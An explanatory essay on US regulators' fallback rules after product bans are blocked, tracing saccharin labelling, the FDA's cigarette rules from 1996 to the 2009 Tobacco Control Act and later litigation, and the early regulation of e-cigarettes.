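# What regulators do after courts or legislatures block an outright ban

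## How a ban gets blocked and which powers remain

A court may block a ban on a product because the regulator lacked the legal power to impose it or the evidence to support it. A legislature may forbid the ban by law or vote down the bill that would have created it, and a president or governor may veto a bill that passed. The product then stays on sale, and regulators usually turn to narrower rules about how firms build, sell, finance or describe it. This has happened with products such as cigarettes, small magnets, encryption software and online gambling. The narrower rules can be almost useless or nearly as restrictive as the ban.

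A *blocked ban* is a prohibition that a regulator or legislature tried to impose, or that people believed it could impose, and that a court, a legislature or a veto stopped. A *fallback rule* is the narrower rule that follows. Cases can be compared on four points: what the court or legislature blocked and on what ground, what replaced the ban, what then happened to use of the product and to the harm, and whether a ban ever came back. The American fight over saccharin is a small case, and old enough that all four are known.

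### Saccharin, 1977 to 2000

In 1969 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned cyclamate, saccharin's main rival, after animal tests. Lawrence Journal-World's *The sweet life* recalls a quip that the ban came "at the drop of a rat". It left saccharin as the only calorie-free sweetener on sale in the United States. On 9 March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin too, because rats in Canadian experiments had developed bladder cancer on very large doses. Critics compared the dose to 800 cans of diet soda a day.

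The size of the dose made no legal difference. The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to the food law in 1958, forbids the FDA to treat an additive as safe if it causes cancer in humans or animals, and does not let the agency weigh benefits against risks. American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine* recounts that FDA officials said they had no choice. Canada announced its own saccharin ban the same day but still allowed cyclamate, which the United States had banned.

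Time reported that millions of Americans responded by rushing to supermarkets to stock up, and that one man asked a Houston store owner for 1,000 cases of Sweet'n Low. In April the FDA relented in part, proposing to allow saccharin as tablets or powder but not in prepared food and drink. Congress still passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which stopped the ban. The vote was 87 to 7 in the Senate and 375 to 23 in the House.

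Congress's block on the saccharin ban was narrower than the vote margins suggest. It lasted 18 months and barred only action based "solely" on studies the government already had, so the FDA could have acted at once on a new study showing harm. Instead of a ban, Congress required a warning on every package near the name of the food. It wrote the exact wording, which included the statement that saccharin "has been determined to cause cancer in laboratory animals". Manufacturers had to supply notices, and shops had to display them. Congress also ordered studies of saccharin's impurities and of whether food law should weigh risks against benefits, which amounted to reviewing the Delaney Clause without changing it.

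The moratorium ran out in May 1979. Congress did not extend it until June 1980 (U.S. Congress, 1980), but the FDA left saccharin on the market for the nearly thirteen months in between. By then, the memory of the vote probably mattered more than the legal bar. Further extensions followed. The FDA formally withdrew its proposed ban in 1991 based on newer studies and did not revive it, and Congress dropped the store notices in 1996. In 2000 the National Toxicology Program, the federal body that lists carcinogens, took saccharin off its list, and Congress ended the label that December through a provision in a spending bill. Packaging World's *Saccharin warning labels removed* pointed out that this route allowed no hearings, and that the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, still cited studies linking saccharin to cancer. The wording stayed in the rules for wine, spirits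 and beer until 2004, when, as Packaging World's *No saccharin warnings for alcoholic beverages* (2004) put it, the alcohol regulator had "finally gotten around" to removing it.

The best evidence on whether the label changed what people bought comes from *Evaluating the Life Cycle of a Product Warning* (1984). Orwin, Schucker and Stokes, two of whom worked at the FDA, modelled diet soft drink sales with a time-series method that predicts each period's sales from the pattern of earlier ones, so a sudden change shows up as a departure from the forecast. They modelled retail prices and news coverage at the same time, to separate the label's effect from that of the scare. The label cut sales by a small but statistically significant amount. The drop was abrupt and had not faded when they wrote.

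A 1979 letter opposing the label, in the online archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that most consumers seemed to ignore the warning and that sales of artificially sweetened products continued "at pre-ban levels". Both findings can be true, because sales can match their old level and still be lower than they would have been without a label. The later paper *Effects of plain packaging, warning labels, and taxes* makes the effect sound larger than it was by citing saccharin as a case in which labels "significantly reduced" sales. The reduction was statistically significant, but it was not large.

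Whether the drop did anyone any good is a separate matter. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, note that saccharin posed minimal dangers next to the products that had carried compulsory warnings until then. Their model of a warning's value sorts consumers into four groups, by whether the product is good or bad for them on balance and whether they stop using it:

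T = Bₙm₁ + Wₙm₂ + Bₚm₃ + Wₚm₄

Here T is the total payoff and each m is the number of people in a group. Bₙ is the gain to people who should stop and do. Bₚ is the loss to people who were better off with the product but gave it up. The two W terms are the worry a warning causes in people who keep using the product. Only the Bₙ term is positive. If saccharin was harmless to humans, m₁ and m₂, the sizes of the groups that should have stopped, were near zero, and the label did net harm, however modest. Nobody could know that in 1977, which is some defence of Congress, but a fallback rule can reduce sales and still leave people worse off overall.

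### The grounds on which bans fail

**No statutory authority.** An agency has only the powers that statutes give it. If a court finds that the statute does not cover the product, the ban fails no matter how strong the evidence is. The Supreme Court ruled on this ground in *FDA v. Brown and Williamson* (2000) that the FDA could not regulate cigarettes. Regulators can still use any powers that other statutes plainly grant to that agency or another one, and states keep their own powers. The agency normally needs the legislature to act before it can try the same ban again.

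Two lines of Supreme Court cases have made this ground easier for challengers to use. One is the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts require clear authorisation from Congress, not vague or general wording, when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. The Court first relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), where it held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a provision on power-plant emissions to shift the country's electricity from coal to other sources. The Court did not object to rules that make individual coal plants run more cleanly. An agency that bans a whole industry under an old, general statute is exposed to the doctrine in a way that an agency requiring a label is not, which is itself a reason to start with the label.

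The other change concerns ambiguous statutes. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if the judges would have read it differently. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means and treat the agency's view as informed opinion. They still give weight to an agency's findings of fact, and where Congress has explicitly left a choice to the agency, they check only that the agency stayed within its authority. Neither doctrine limits what Congress or a state legislature may prohibit.

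**Inadequate evidence or cost-benefit findings.** Sometimes an agency has the power to ban a product but fails to justify the ban. The standard example is the EPA's 1989 ban on most asbestos products, most of which a federal appeals court threw out in 1991 in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The statute required the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that gave adequate protection. The court found that the agency had not seriously examined milder options and had accepted costs that, for some products, reached tens of millions of dollars per life saved. The ban survived for products that had already gone out of production. This is in principle the mildest kind of defeat, since the agency can build a better record and issue the rule again. But the EPA waited until Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016, and it banned the last form of asbestos still entering the country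 in 2024.

A ruling that a ban violates a constitutional right binds legislatures as well as agencies, and an ordinary statute cannot undo it. The government may still try a narrower law. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty because it covered far too much lawful material. Congress passed a tighter ban on "crush videos" within the year. Products that consist largely of speech get the most protection, but speech protections can also limit fallback rules such as warning labels. Robinson and colleagues describe how tobacco companies sued over the graphic cigarette warnings that the FDA issued in 2011, arguing that the pictures aimed to provoke emotion rather than simply inform. A federal appeals court ruled against the FDA in 2012, saying that it had not produced "a shred of evidence" that the pictures would reduce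 smoking. An agency that requires a label instead of a ban may therefore still need evidence that the label works.

Under **preemption**, federal law displaces conflicting state law. Congress may set a federal floor, which lets states be stricter, or a federal ceiling, which does not. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's rules on pigs too weak to walk because federal meat law bars states from adding their own requirements for slaughterhouses. The Court contrasted these rules with state bans on butchering horses, which were broader but on firmer legal ground because they keep the animals out of the slaughterhouse altogether. States keep whatever powers Congress has left to them, often including land use, taxation and their own purchasing. In some fields, especially nuclear power, the result depends on the state's purpose in acting. A state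 whose law is preempted can try again on a subject outside the federal law, or ask Congress to change that law.

If a bill to ban a product fails, regulators keep all their existing powers, and the sponsors can try again next session. A statute that forbids regulation may also take away the fallback rules. Congress blocked the saccharin ban but supplied a replacement, whereas since 1976 it has barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating firearms and ammunition at all. Congress can also cancel a recent federal rule by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act, and the agency may not then reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a later law allows it.

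A court can block a ban temporarily with a *preliminary injunction*, which suspends the law while a lawsuit against it proceeds. The judge bases this decision on an estimate of who will probably win. The injunction is not a final ruling, but a government that expects to lose will often rewrite the law without waiting for one.

### What a regulator can use instead

Most fallback rules belong to one of the kinds below, and many statutes combine several.

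| Kind of rule | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct rule | How people may sell, advertise or use the product | The minimum age of 21 for buying alcohol in the United States |
| Design rule | How makers must build the product, or how it must perform | Child-resistant caps on medicine bottles |
| Disclosure rule | What firms must tell users, the public or the government | The saccharin label |
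| Premarket approval | Whether a product may go on sale before a regulator has reviewed and authorised it | New prescription drugs |
| Chokepoint rule | An intermediary that the product depends on | A 2006 US law that makes banks block payments to illegal gambling sites |

Any of these can become a *de facto ban*, a rule that isn't called a ban but leaves few or no lawful products on the market. A tax can have the same effect. In 1912 Congress wanted to end the use of white phosphorus in matches, which was destroying the jaws of factory workers, but doubted that it could prohibit the matches directly. It taxed them so heavily that nobody could sell them at a profit. Ordinary taxes have smaller effects. *Effects of plain packaging, warning labels, and taxes* cites an evaluation of Mexico's 10% tax on sugary drinks that found purchases in 2014 were on average about 6% lower than they would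 have been without it.

A government can also sue. The Consumer Product Safety Commission sued the makers of all-terrain vehicles in 1987, and the settlement ended sales of new three-wheeled models, which tip over easily, so the agency got a ban without issuing a rule. Viscusi (1996), in *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, interprets the settlement as an implicit admission that no warning could make the machines safe enough. Finally, a regulator can ask for a new statute, which is slow but is the only complete remedy when it lacks the authority to act.

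Regulators usually try disclosure first because it costs little and meets the least opposition. Viscusi treats warnings as a middle option between no regulation and a ban: cautious people can avoid the product and others can keep using it. But warnings work only if the people at risk read them. Viscusi cites a survey in Utah, where 73% of residents drank alcohol but only 35% recalled reading the warning on it. Buyers also have little reason to consider harm to other people. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service concludes that labels suit products on which consumers' tastes differ widely, and that bans, production standards and taxes may do better when the harm falls on others.

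Labels also influence manufacturers, and this may be their larger effect. From 2006 the FDA required food labels to state the grams of trans fat, a cheap fat that raises the risk of heart disease. Robinson and colleagues explain why a manufacturer might change its recipe even if few shoppers read the label. Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing the fat would raise total demand for a type of food by 15%. A monopolist might not change its recipe for that gain. In a competitive market, the first firm to remove the fat could gain perhaps 40%, mostly from its rivals, who would then have to follow. This mechanism is sound, and it protects people who never look at a label.

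### Why the results are hard to judge

A change in use after a fallback rule proves little if use was already moving in the same direction. Measuring the rule's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it, which is easier with local programmes. Levy and colleagues (1985), whose abstract was published by the FDA's food-safety centre, CFSAN, studied a supermarket chain that put shelf markers beside low-salt, low-fat and similar products in Washington but not in Baltimore. Over two years, sales of the marked products rose 4 to 8 percent more in Washington, an effect described in the abstract as modest compared with other influences on what people buy. A national rule leaves no such comparison city. Orwin and colleagues could compare the market only with its own past, which included a buying panic in March 1977 that a careless before-and-after comparison would have treated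 as normal demand.

A label's effect is also hard to separate from other changes happening at the same time. While the trans fat label was taking effect, local governments were banning the fat in restaurants and plaintiffs were suing food companies, so the new recipes can't all be credited to the label. In 1983, the FDA approved a rival sweetener, aspartame, for soft drinks. After that, a fall in saccharin use could mean that people feared saccharin or that they preferred the taste of something else.

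A rule can also cause *displacement*, the movement of users to suppliers it does not reach. This can happen within a single shop. In Whitehorse, in Canada's Yukon, officials put cancer warnings and drinking guidelines on most alcohol containers. *The Arrogance of Power*, a commentary on the website of a temperance campaign group, reports a 2020 analysis by Zhao and colleagues in which sales of labelled products fell 6.6% relative to neighbouring regions while sales of unlabelled ones rose 6.9%. Unlabelled products were a small share of the market, so total drinking still seems to have fallen. Counting only labelled products would have overstated the fall, and the researchers could see the shift only because both kinds were sold through the same tills. When buyers move to a foreign website or a street dealer, their purchases drop out of the official figures, which makes the rule look more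 successful than it is.

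## Cigarettes: from a failed FDA rule to a new statute

In August 1996 the FDA issued its first rule on ordinary cigarettes. It left them on sale to adults and limited only how companies could sell, advertise and label them. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in *FDA v. Brown and Williamson*. The majority concluded that the law behind the rule would have obliged the FDA to ban cigarettes, and that Congress plainly wanted them to stay on the market. Nine years after the ruling, Congress passed a statute that gave the agency power over cigarettes without obliging it to ban them.

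### The 1996 rule

The FDA aimed its rule at teenagers because most smokers start young. Its *Regulations Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco* (1996) reported that 82% of adults who had ever smoked had their first cigarette before age 18. Smoking was falling among most adults but rising among the young. In 1995 about 33.5% of high school seniors had smoked in the previous 30 days, up more than a fifth since 1991.

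The rule barred shops from selling cigarettes or smokeless tobacco to anyone under 18 and made them check photo identification for buyers under 27. Shops could not sell fewer than 20 cigarettes at a time, and companies could not hand out free samples. The rule allowed vending machines and self-service displays only in places that never admitted minors. All 50 states already prohibited sales to minors, so the age limit mostly added federal enforcement and a duty to check identification.

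The FDA's rule also required print advertisements to use only black text on a white background unless nearly all of a publication's readers were adults. It prohibited outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or public playground, hats and T-shirts with a cigarette brand on them, and sponsorship of sport or concerts in a brand's name. Every package had to carry the words "A Nicotine-Delivery Device for Persons 18 or Older".

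That phrase came from the FDA's legal theory. The food and drug law defines a drug, in part, as an article other than food "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and defines a device in similar terms. Nicotine sedates, stimulates and suppresses appetite, so the FDA called it a drug and called the cigarette a device for delivering it. The agency relied on a provision that lets it restrict the sale of a device when there would otherwise be no "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective.

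The word "intended" posed the main difficulty because manufacturers no longer made medical claims for cigarettes. The FDA argued that companies intend the effects for which they know customers buy their products, and it used the industry's own documents to show what companies knew. *Tobacco Unregulated* (Gilhooley, 2002) describes how the agency hired people with FBI and Secret Service experience for its investigation and gave informants code names. In one of the industry documents, a 1963 memorandum, Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company was in the business of selling "nicotine, an addictive drug".

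The agency also explained why it was not proposing a ban. It estimated that 77% to 92% of the country's 50 million smokers were addicted. It doubted that the health system could treat them all if cigarettes were suddenly taken off the market, and it expected that a black market would emerge, selling cigarettes that might be more dangerous than the legal ones.

### Why the Supreme Court struck it down

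The companies sued in North Carolina. The judge upheld the FDA's authority over tobacco but struck down its advertising limits, and let only the ban on sales to minors go ahead during the appeal. In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had no authority over tobacco, and on 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four.

In the majority opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor assumed for the sake of argument that companies could "intend" nicotine's effects, and reasoned from the rest of the statute. The FDA may leave a drug or device on the market only if it is safe for its intended use, meaning that the likely benefit to the user's health outweighs the risk. The agency had written that tobacco kills more than 400,000 Americans a year and that cigarettes are unsafe.

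Two parts of the law would then each have led to a ban. First, it is illegal to sell a "misbranded" device, which includes any device that is dangerous to health when people use it as its label suggests, and no instructions can make smoking safe. Second, the FDA must sort every device into one of three classes. Cigarettes would have had to go into Class III, where makers need premarket approval, and the agency may not approve a device without reasonable assurance of its safety.

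Congress had shown that it did not want to ban cigarettes. Since 1965 it had passed six statutes on tobacco and health, all on the assumption that cigarettes would remain on sale. The statutes required warnings, took cigarette advertising off radio and television, and pressed states to stop sales to minors. O'Connor concluded that if cigarettes could not be safe under the food and drug law, and the FDA could not ban them, "they simply do not fit".

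The FDA had anticipated this problem. It argued that a judgment about safety should include the consequences of a ban, and that restricted cigarettes were therefore "safe" compared with prohibited ones. O'Connor replied that safety under the law depends on what the product does to the person using it. The FDA's reading would have required it to count continued smoking as a health benefit in a rule designed to reduce smoking.

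O'Connor also relied on history. From 1914 until 1995, the FDA and its predecessor had said they had no power over tobacco unless the seller made medical claims, and Congress had rejected several bills that would have granted that power. She added that Congress was unlikely to have delegated such an important decision so obscurely, and later courts developed this reasoning into the major questions doctrine.

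Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, argued that cigarettes fit the definition because nicotine acts chemically on the brain, smokers want that effect, and the companies knew this. In answer to the majority's main argument, he wrote that if the law required the FDA to ban unsafe devices, that could just as well mean the agency had to ban cigarettes as that it had no power over them. But he did not think the law imposed that duty. Under the section on banned devices, the agency "may" start proceedings against a dangerous device, and other sections offer milder remedies.

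Breyer's dissent gave a hypothetical example. Suppose that unregulated smoking kills four people in every 1,000, regulated smoking kills one, and a ban kills two because of the black market. An agency required to choose the ban would cause twice as many deaths as regulation would have allowed. Breyer also cited the FDA's attempt to ban saccharin as an example of what can result from such a rigid reading.

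Breyer's reading made for better policy, and Congress later adopted something close to it. But it fits the misbranding provision badly, because a product does not become less dangerous to its user when a ban would be worse. O'Connor's argument is weak because a duty to ban does not by itself imply a lack of authority. She needs the later tobacco statutes for that step, and they are mixed evidence. Congress had also failed to pass bills that would have denied the FDA power over tobacco, and in 1997 it passed a law that expressly took no position on the question.

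Gilhooley blames the agency's strategy. The commissioner, David Kessler, thought winning jurisdiction "far more important" than any particular rule, and claimed authority over nicotine in general while regulating only sales and marketing to the young. Gilhooley argues that a claim limited to youth smoking might have survived. There is good reason to think so, because any duty to ban cigarettes would then have applied only to sales to minors, and Congress already supported banning those. But the FDA's long record of denying its own authority would still have counted against it, and might have been enough to persuade five justices to reject the claim.

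### Lawsuits, taxes and smoke-free laws

The states had already begun suing the tobacco companies in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In June 1997 the two sides agreed on a national deal that would have given the FDA power over tobacco, but it needed legislation, and the Senate bill died a year later. Four states settled on their own. In November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the largest manufacturers. This agreement did not need a vote in Congress, and it gave the FDA no power over tobacco.

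The companies agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and the payments continue after that. The amounts rise with inflation and fall when the companies ship fewer cigarettes, so they work much like a tax on each pack. Manufacturers raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost at once. States could spend the money as they liked, and most spent little of it on preventing smoking.

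The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement ended tobacco billboards, advertisements on buses and trains, cartoon characters in advertising, and branded merchandise, and it limited each company's brand-name sponsorships. The FDA had tried to impose many of these restrictions in 1996. Because the companies had consented to the agreement, they had no First Amendment claim. Massachusetts did not have the companies' consent when it prohibited outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. In *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal labelling law preempted the rule for cigarettes and that the First Amendment barred it for cigars and smokeless tobacco.

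Taxes and smoke-free laws did not depend on the FDA. The average state cigarette tax rose from about 42 cents a pack in 2000 to more than $1.90 in 2024, and the federal tax rose from 39 cents to $1.01 on 1 April 2009. The number of states prohibiting smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars grew from zero at the end of 2000 to 25 ten years later.

### The 2009 Act and the bargain in section 907

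In 2004 members of Congress introduced a new bill to give the FDA authority over tobacco. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Final Rule Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes and Smokeless Tobacco* traces its path through four Congresses until President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on 22 June 2009. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, had backed limited FDA regulation since 2001. Some rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising and new products tend to protect the market leader.

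Congress set a new standard for cigarettes instead of using the old test of safety and effectiveness. The FDA must show that a tobacco rule is appropriate for protecting public health, counting risks and benefits across the whole population, including people who do not smoke. New tobacco products need premarket approval unless they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale or only a minor modification of one. The same requirement later gave the FDA its power over e-cigarettes.

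Section 907 lets the FDA set *product standards*, which are design rules for tobacco. These can limit nicotine and require makers to reduce or remove harmful ingredients. Congress wrote the first standard itself, which banned cigarettes with flavours such as fruit, clove or chocolate from September 2009 but exempted menthol. The FDA may not ban all cigarettes, or all products in other classes such as cigars and smokeless tobacco, or require makers to reduce nicotine yields to zero, because Congress reserved those decisions for itself.

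The FDA could now find cigarettes deadly without having to take them off the market, which removed the difficulty that had defeated the 1996 rule. Section 907 also requires the agency to consider a standard's side effects, including demand for contraband. In 2000 the Supreme Court majority had held that the FDA could not leave cigarettes on sale for that kind of reason.

Under the Act, only the FDA may set standards for how companies make cigarettes, but states may restrict sales more tightly than federal law does, or ban them. Massachusetts in 2020 and California in 2022 used this power to end sales of menthol cigarettes.

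Congress also ordered the FDA to reissue the 1996 rule, and most of it took effect in June 2010. The agency left out the billboard restriction because of the *Lorillard* decision. In 2012 the Sixth Circuit appeals court struck down the requirement for black-and-white advertisements. The sales provisions, the least controversial part in 1996, survived best.

Enforcing the Act has since become harder. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, threw out an FDA fine on a retailer for selling unauthorised tobacco products, holding that the penalty violated the Seventh Amendment right to a jury trial (Dickos 2026, *Barn-Burned*).

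### Graphic warnings

Cigarette packs still carry one of four text warnings that Congress wrote in 1984, usually on the side and covering about 5% of the surface. The 2009 Act required nine new ones in their place, such as "Smoking can kill you", and required the FDA to add colour pictures. The words and picture together must fill the top half of the front and back of each pack. No pack had carried the new warnings by August 2026.

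The main constitutional question is how far the government may compel a company to speak. The Supreme Court has two tests for commercial messages. *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a state ban on advertising electricity, requires a substantial government interest, evidence that the rule directly advances it, and a rule no broader than necessary. *Zauderer* (1985), a case about an Ohio lawyer's newspaper advertisements, set a test for required disclosures that is easier for the government to meet. If the information is purely factual and uncontroversial, the rule need only be reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. The outcome of a lawsuit over warnings therefore depends heavily on which test the judges choose.

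In March 2012 the Sixth Circuit upheld the Act's requirement for pictures in principle, reasoning that some pictures, such as a drawing of a diseased lung, are plainly factual. Five months later the D.C. Circuit struck down the pictures the FDA had chosen. They included a dead body and a crying woman, and came with the number of a quit-smoking hotline. The judges thought the images were meant to shock rather than inform, and applied the *Central Hudson* test. The FDA had justified the rule as a way to reduce smoking, but it estimated a reduction of only 0.088 percentage points, which it conceded was generally indistinguishable from zero.

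The FDA issued a second rule in 2020, after paediatricians sued over the delay. This time a medical illustrator drew realistic images of diseases, and the agency said its purpose was to improve public understanding of the risks, not to reduce smoking. It therefore no longer had to prove that pictures make people quit. Judge Jerry Smith (2024), writing for the Fifth Circuit, applied *Zauderer* and upheld the warnings. He reasoned that a statement can be factual even if it upsets people, and that a reasonable viewer would interpret each picture using the text beside it. He considered a statement controversial only if its truth is unsettled or its subject is a live political dispute, and the companies did not dispute the medical claims. They also kept half of the front and back of the pack and 80% of each advertisement.

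The companies then raised a statutory objection, that the FDA had rewritten most of Congress's nine texts and ended up with eleven. A Texas judge, Campbell Barker, postponed the rule in January 2025, which kept the FDA from starting to enforce it in February 2026, as Raymond reported for Reuters. In August 2026 Judge Don Willett (2026), again for the Fifth Circuit, upheld the postponement. The Act requires each pack to bear "one of the following labels" and lists nine. Willett held that the FDA's power to "adjust" the text of a label probably does not include adding labels.

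The FDA had said that it was not trying to change behaviour. This stated purpose had helped the agency in 2024, but in this case it led the judges to see little harm in a delay.

A federal judge in Georgia vacated the same rule in 2025 because the FDA had not disclosed important data during the rulemaking, but accepted the agency's power to change the number of warnings. The FDA has appealed, and *Philip Morris Urges 11th Circ. To Affirm FDA Rule Toss* (Caulder, 2026) reports that the company has asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling. The agency must overcome both orders to save the rule. It could avoid the dispute over the number of warnings by starting again with Congress's nine texts and the newer style of picture, but that would take another rulemaking, and manufacturers would then have 15 months to comply.

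### Menthol and low-nicotine cigarettes

The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022 under section 907, which plainly allows the agency to ban an ingredient. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) reports that menthols make up more than a third of cigarettes sold in the United States and that about 80% of Black smokers use them. It cites research suggesting that a ban could prevent 650,000 early deaths over four decades.

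The proposal drew about 175,000 comments in three months. Researchers at Rutgers University found that 97% were form letters against the ban and nearly half of the letters used wording from campaigns by the tobacco companies Altria and Reynolds American. The Biden administration postponed the ban indefinitely in April 2024, citing the volume of comments, and the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025.

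The letters may have been more an excuse than a reason. Steven Balla, who studies regulation at George Washington University, told The Examination that agencies normally respond to the substance of comments rather than their number. The White House was also worried about Black voters in an election year, and some civil rights and police groups, several with tobacco industry funding, warned of smuggling and biased policing. Researchers have found neither after menthol bans in Canada and the European Union. The FDA had the legal power it lacked in 2000, and no court had stopped it, but it did not have the political support to act.

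In January 2025 the FDA proposed to limit nicotine to 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, roughly 96% below the average cigarette's level of about 17. Section 907 bars the FDA from requiring zero nicotine, but it is unclear whether the section also rules out a cut this large. Opponents can call the proposal a de facto ban because few smokers would choose such a cigarette. The FDA can answer that the limit is above zero and that it has already authorised a brand of very low-nicotine cigarettes.

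The main worry is that smokers would smoke more to make up for the missing nicotine. In *Randomized Trial of Reduced-Nicotine Standards for Cigarettes* (Donny et al., 2015), 840 smokers used either their usual brand or cigarettes at one of several nicotine levels for six weeks. By the end, those given cigarettes with 2.4 milligrams of nicotine or less per gram of tobacco were smoking about 15 to 16 a day, compared with 21 or 22 for those with normal levels. But a six-week trial with free cigarettes cannot show how people would behave if they could get ordinary cigarettes only from smugglers. The FDA took comments on the proposal until September 2025, and it has no legal force unless the agency makes it final.

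### Smoking since 2000

Two long-running surveys show how far smoking has fallen. The federal National Health Interview Survey covers households, and the University of Michigan's Monitoring the Future covers school students.

| Year | Adults who smoke cigarettes | High school seniors who smoked in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 23.3% | 31.4% |
| 2009 | 20.6% | 20.1% |
| 2019 | 14.0% | 5.7% |
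| 2024 | 9.9% | 2.5% |

Smoking among high school seniors peaked at 36.5% in 1997 and had fallen by nearly half before the FDA gained its new powers. The only part of the 1996 rule that could have contributed to the decline is the brief federal enforcement of the ban on sales to minors. The graphic warnings, the menthol ban and the nicotine limit cannot have contributed because none has taken effect.

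Price explains some of the decline. In 1989 California raised its cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and spent part of the money on anti-smoking programmes. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) compares California with a weighted average of other states that had matched its cigarette sales until then. By 2000 Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person each year than this comparison predicted. The method cannot separate the effect of the tax from that of the programmes.

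Huang and Chaloupka (2012) come closer to isolating the effect of price in *The Impact of the 2009 Federal Tobacco Excise Tax Increase on Youth Tobacco Use*, which uses Monitoring the Future data to measure youth smoking after the April 2009 tax increase. The share of students who had smoked in the past 30 days immediately fell by between 9.7% and 13.3%. They estimated that the increase had reduced the number of teenage smokers by at least 220,000 by May, a month before the Tobacco Control Act became law. Comparing smoking rates in 2008 and 2010 would wrongly attribute that drop to the Act.

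The settlement's price rise reduced smoking among pregnant women less than economists expected. Earlier research implied that the 45-cent increase would reduce smoking in pregnancy by 7% to 21%. Levy and Meara (2006), in *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement on Prenatal Smoking*, examined records of 9.8 million births and found a much smaller fall after allowing for the existing downward trend. Pregnant women are not typical smokers, so this result is weak evidence about teenagers, who usually respond more strongly to price.

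Adult smoking has fallen faster since 2009 than in the decade before. The Act may have contributed, but so may higher taxes, national quitting campaigns and the spread of e-cigarettes. The flavour ban is easier to study than most of the Act because it removed particular products on a known date. *Influence of the Flavored Cigarette Ban on Adolescent Tobacco Use* (Courtemanche, Palmer and Pesko, 2017) compared student surveys from before and after the ban, and associated it with a 17% fall in the probability that a student smoked cigarettes. The ban was also associated with a 34% rise in cigar use and a 55% rise in pipe use, both of which could still come in flavours, and the young people who kept smoking cigarettes moved towards menthol. The use of any tobacco product fell by only 6%. Because the ban covered the whole country at once, there was no unaffected state to compare, so even that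 6% may include the effects of other changes.

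## E-cigarettes: approval as a near-ban

An e-cigarette heats liquid nicotine into a vapour that the user inhales, without burning tobacco. The first went on sale in the United States in 2007, two years before Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco, and the agency tried to keep them out of the country by treating them as illegal medicines. After a court stopped it in 2010, the FDA brought e-cigarettes under the Tobacco Control Act, which requires approval for each new product. By May 2026 it had approved 45 of the more than six million products submitted, and shops were still selling large numbers of the rest.

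### The import ban and Sottera v. FDA

On 15 April 2009 the FDA refused entry to a shipment of e-cigarettes belonging to Sottera, which trades as NJOY, classing them as unapproved drug-device combinations. No e-cigarette was approved as a medicine and the importers bought theirs overseas, so the policy worked as a ban. NJOY and another importer sued. In January 2010 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted a preliminary injunction in *Smoking Everywhere, Inc. v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2010).

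The FDA relied on the same definition of a drug that had failed for cigarettes in *Brown and Williamson*. It argued that the Supreme Court's decision protected only products that Congress had regulated by name, such as cigarettes and smokeless tobacco. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010). The Supreme Court had relied on the FDA's long-standing position that it had no power over tobacco unless the seller made health claims, and that position covered tobacco products in general. NJOY extracted its nicotine from tobacco plants and sold its product for "smoking pleasure", so the FDA could regulate it only as a tobacco product. The agency could treat an e-cigarette as a drug only if the seller marketed it as a treatment.

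The FDA had one good counterexample, a 1987 warning to the maker of Favor, a smokeless nicotine inhaler, that the company was selling an unapproved drug even though it made no health claims. The judges gave this little weight because nobody had challenged the warning in court, and because the FDA had since told the Supreme Court that it had only ever treated tobacco products as drugs when sellers made such claims. The FDA also warned that if it lost, it could not push e-cigarettes towards safer designs. The judges replied that the new Tobacco Control Act already let it restrict sales and advertising and set product standards.

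Under the ruling, a company that tells the public its e-cigarette helps people quit smoking risks having the FDA regulate the product as a drug. But to get approval for it as a tobacco product, the same company has to persuade the FDA that smokers will switch to it.

### Premarket approval after 2016

The 2009 Act initially applied only to cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco. To regulate any other product under the Act, the FDA first had to issue a rule "deeming" it a tobacco product, and it did not do so for e-cigarettes until May 2016. By then, 11.2 million American adults were using them, according to an estimate the Supreme Court cites in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025).

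Under the Act, a tobacco product is new if it was not on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007, and a new product needs authorisation. Hardly any e-cigarettes were on sale then, so the rule made almost the entire market illegal. Sales continued only because the FDA agreed not to enforce the requirement while companies applied. It set an application deadline of August 2018 and later tried to extend it to 2022. Paediatricians sued, and a federal court eventually set the deadline at 9 September 2020.

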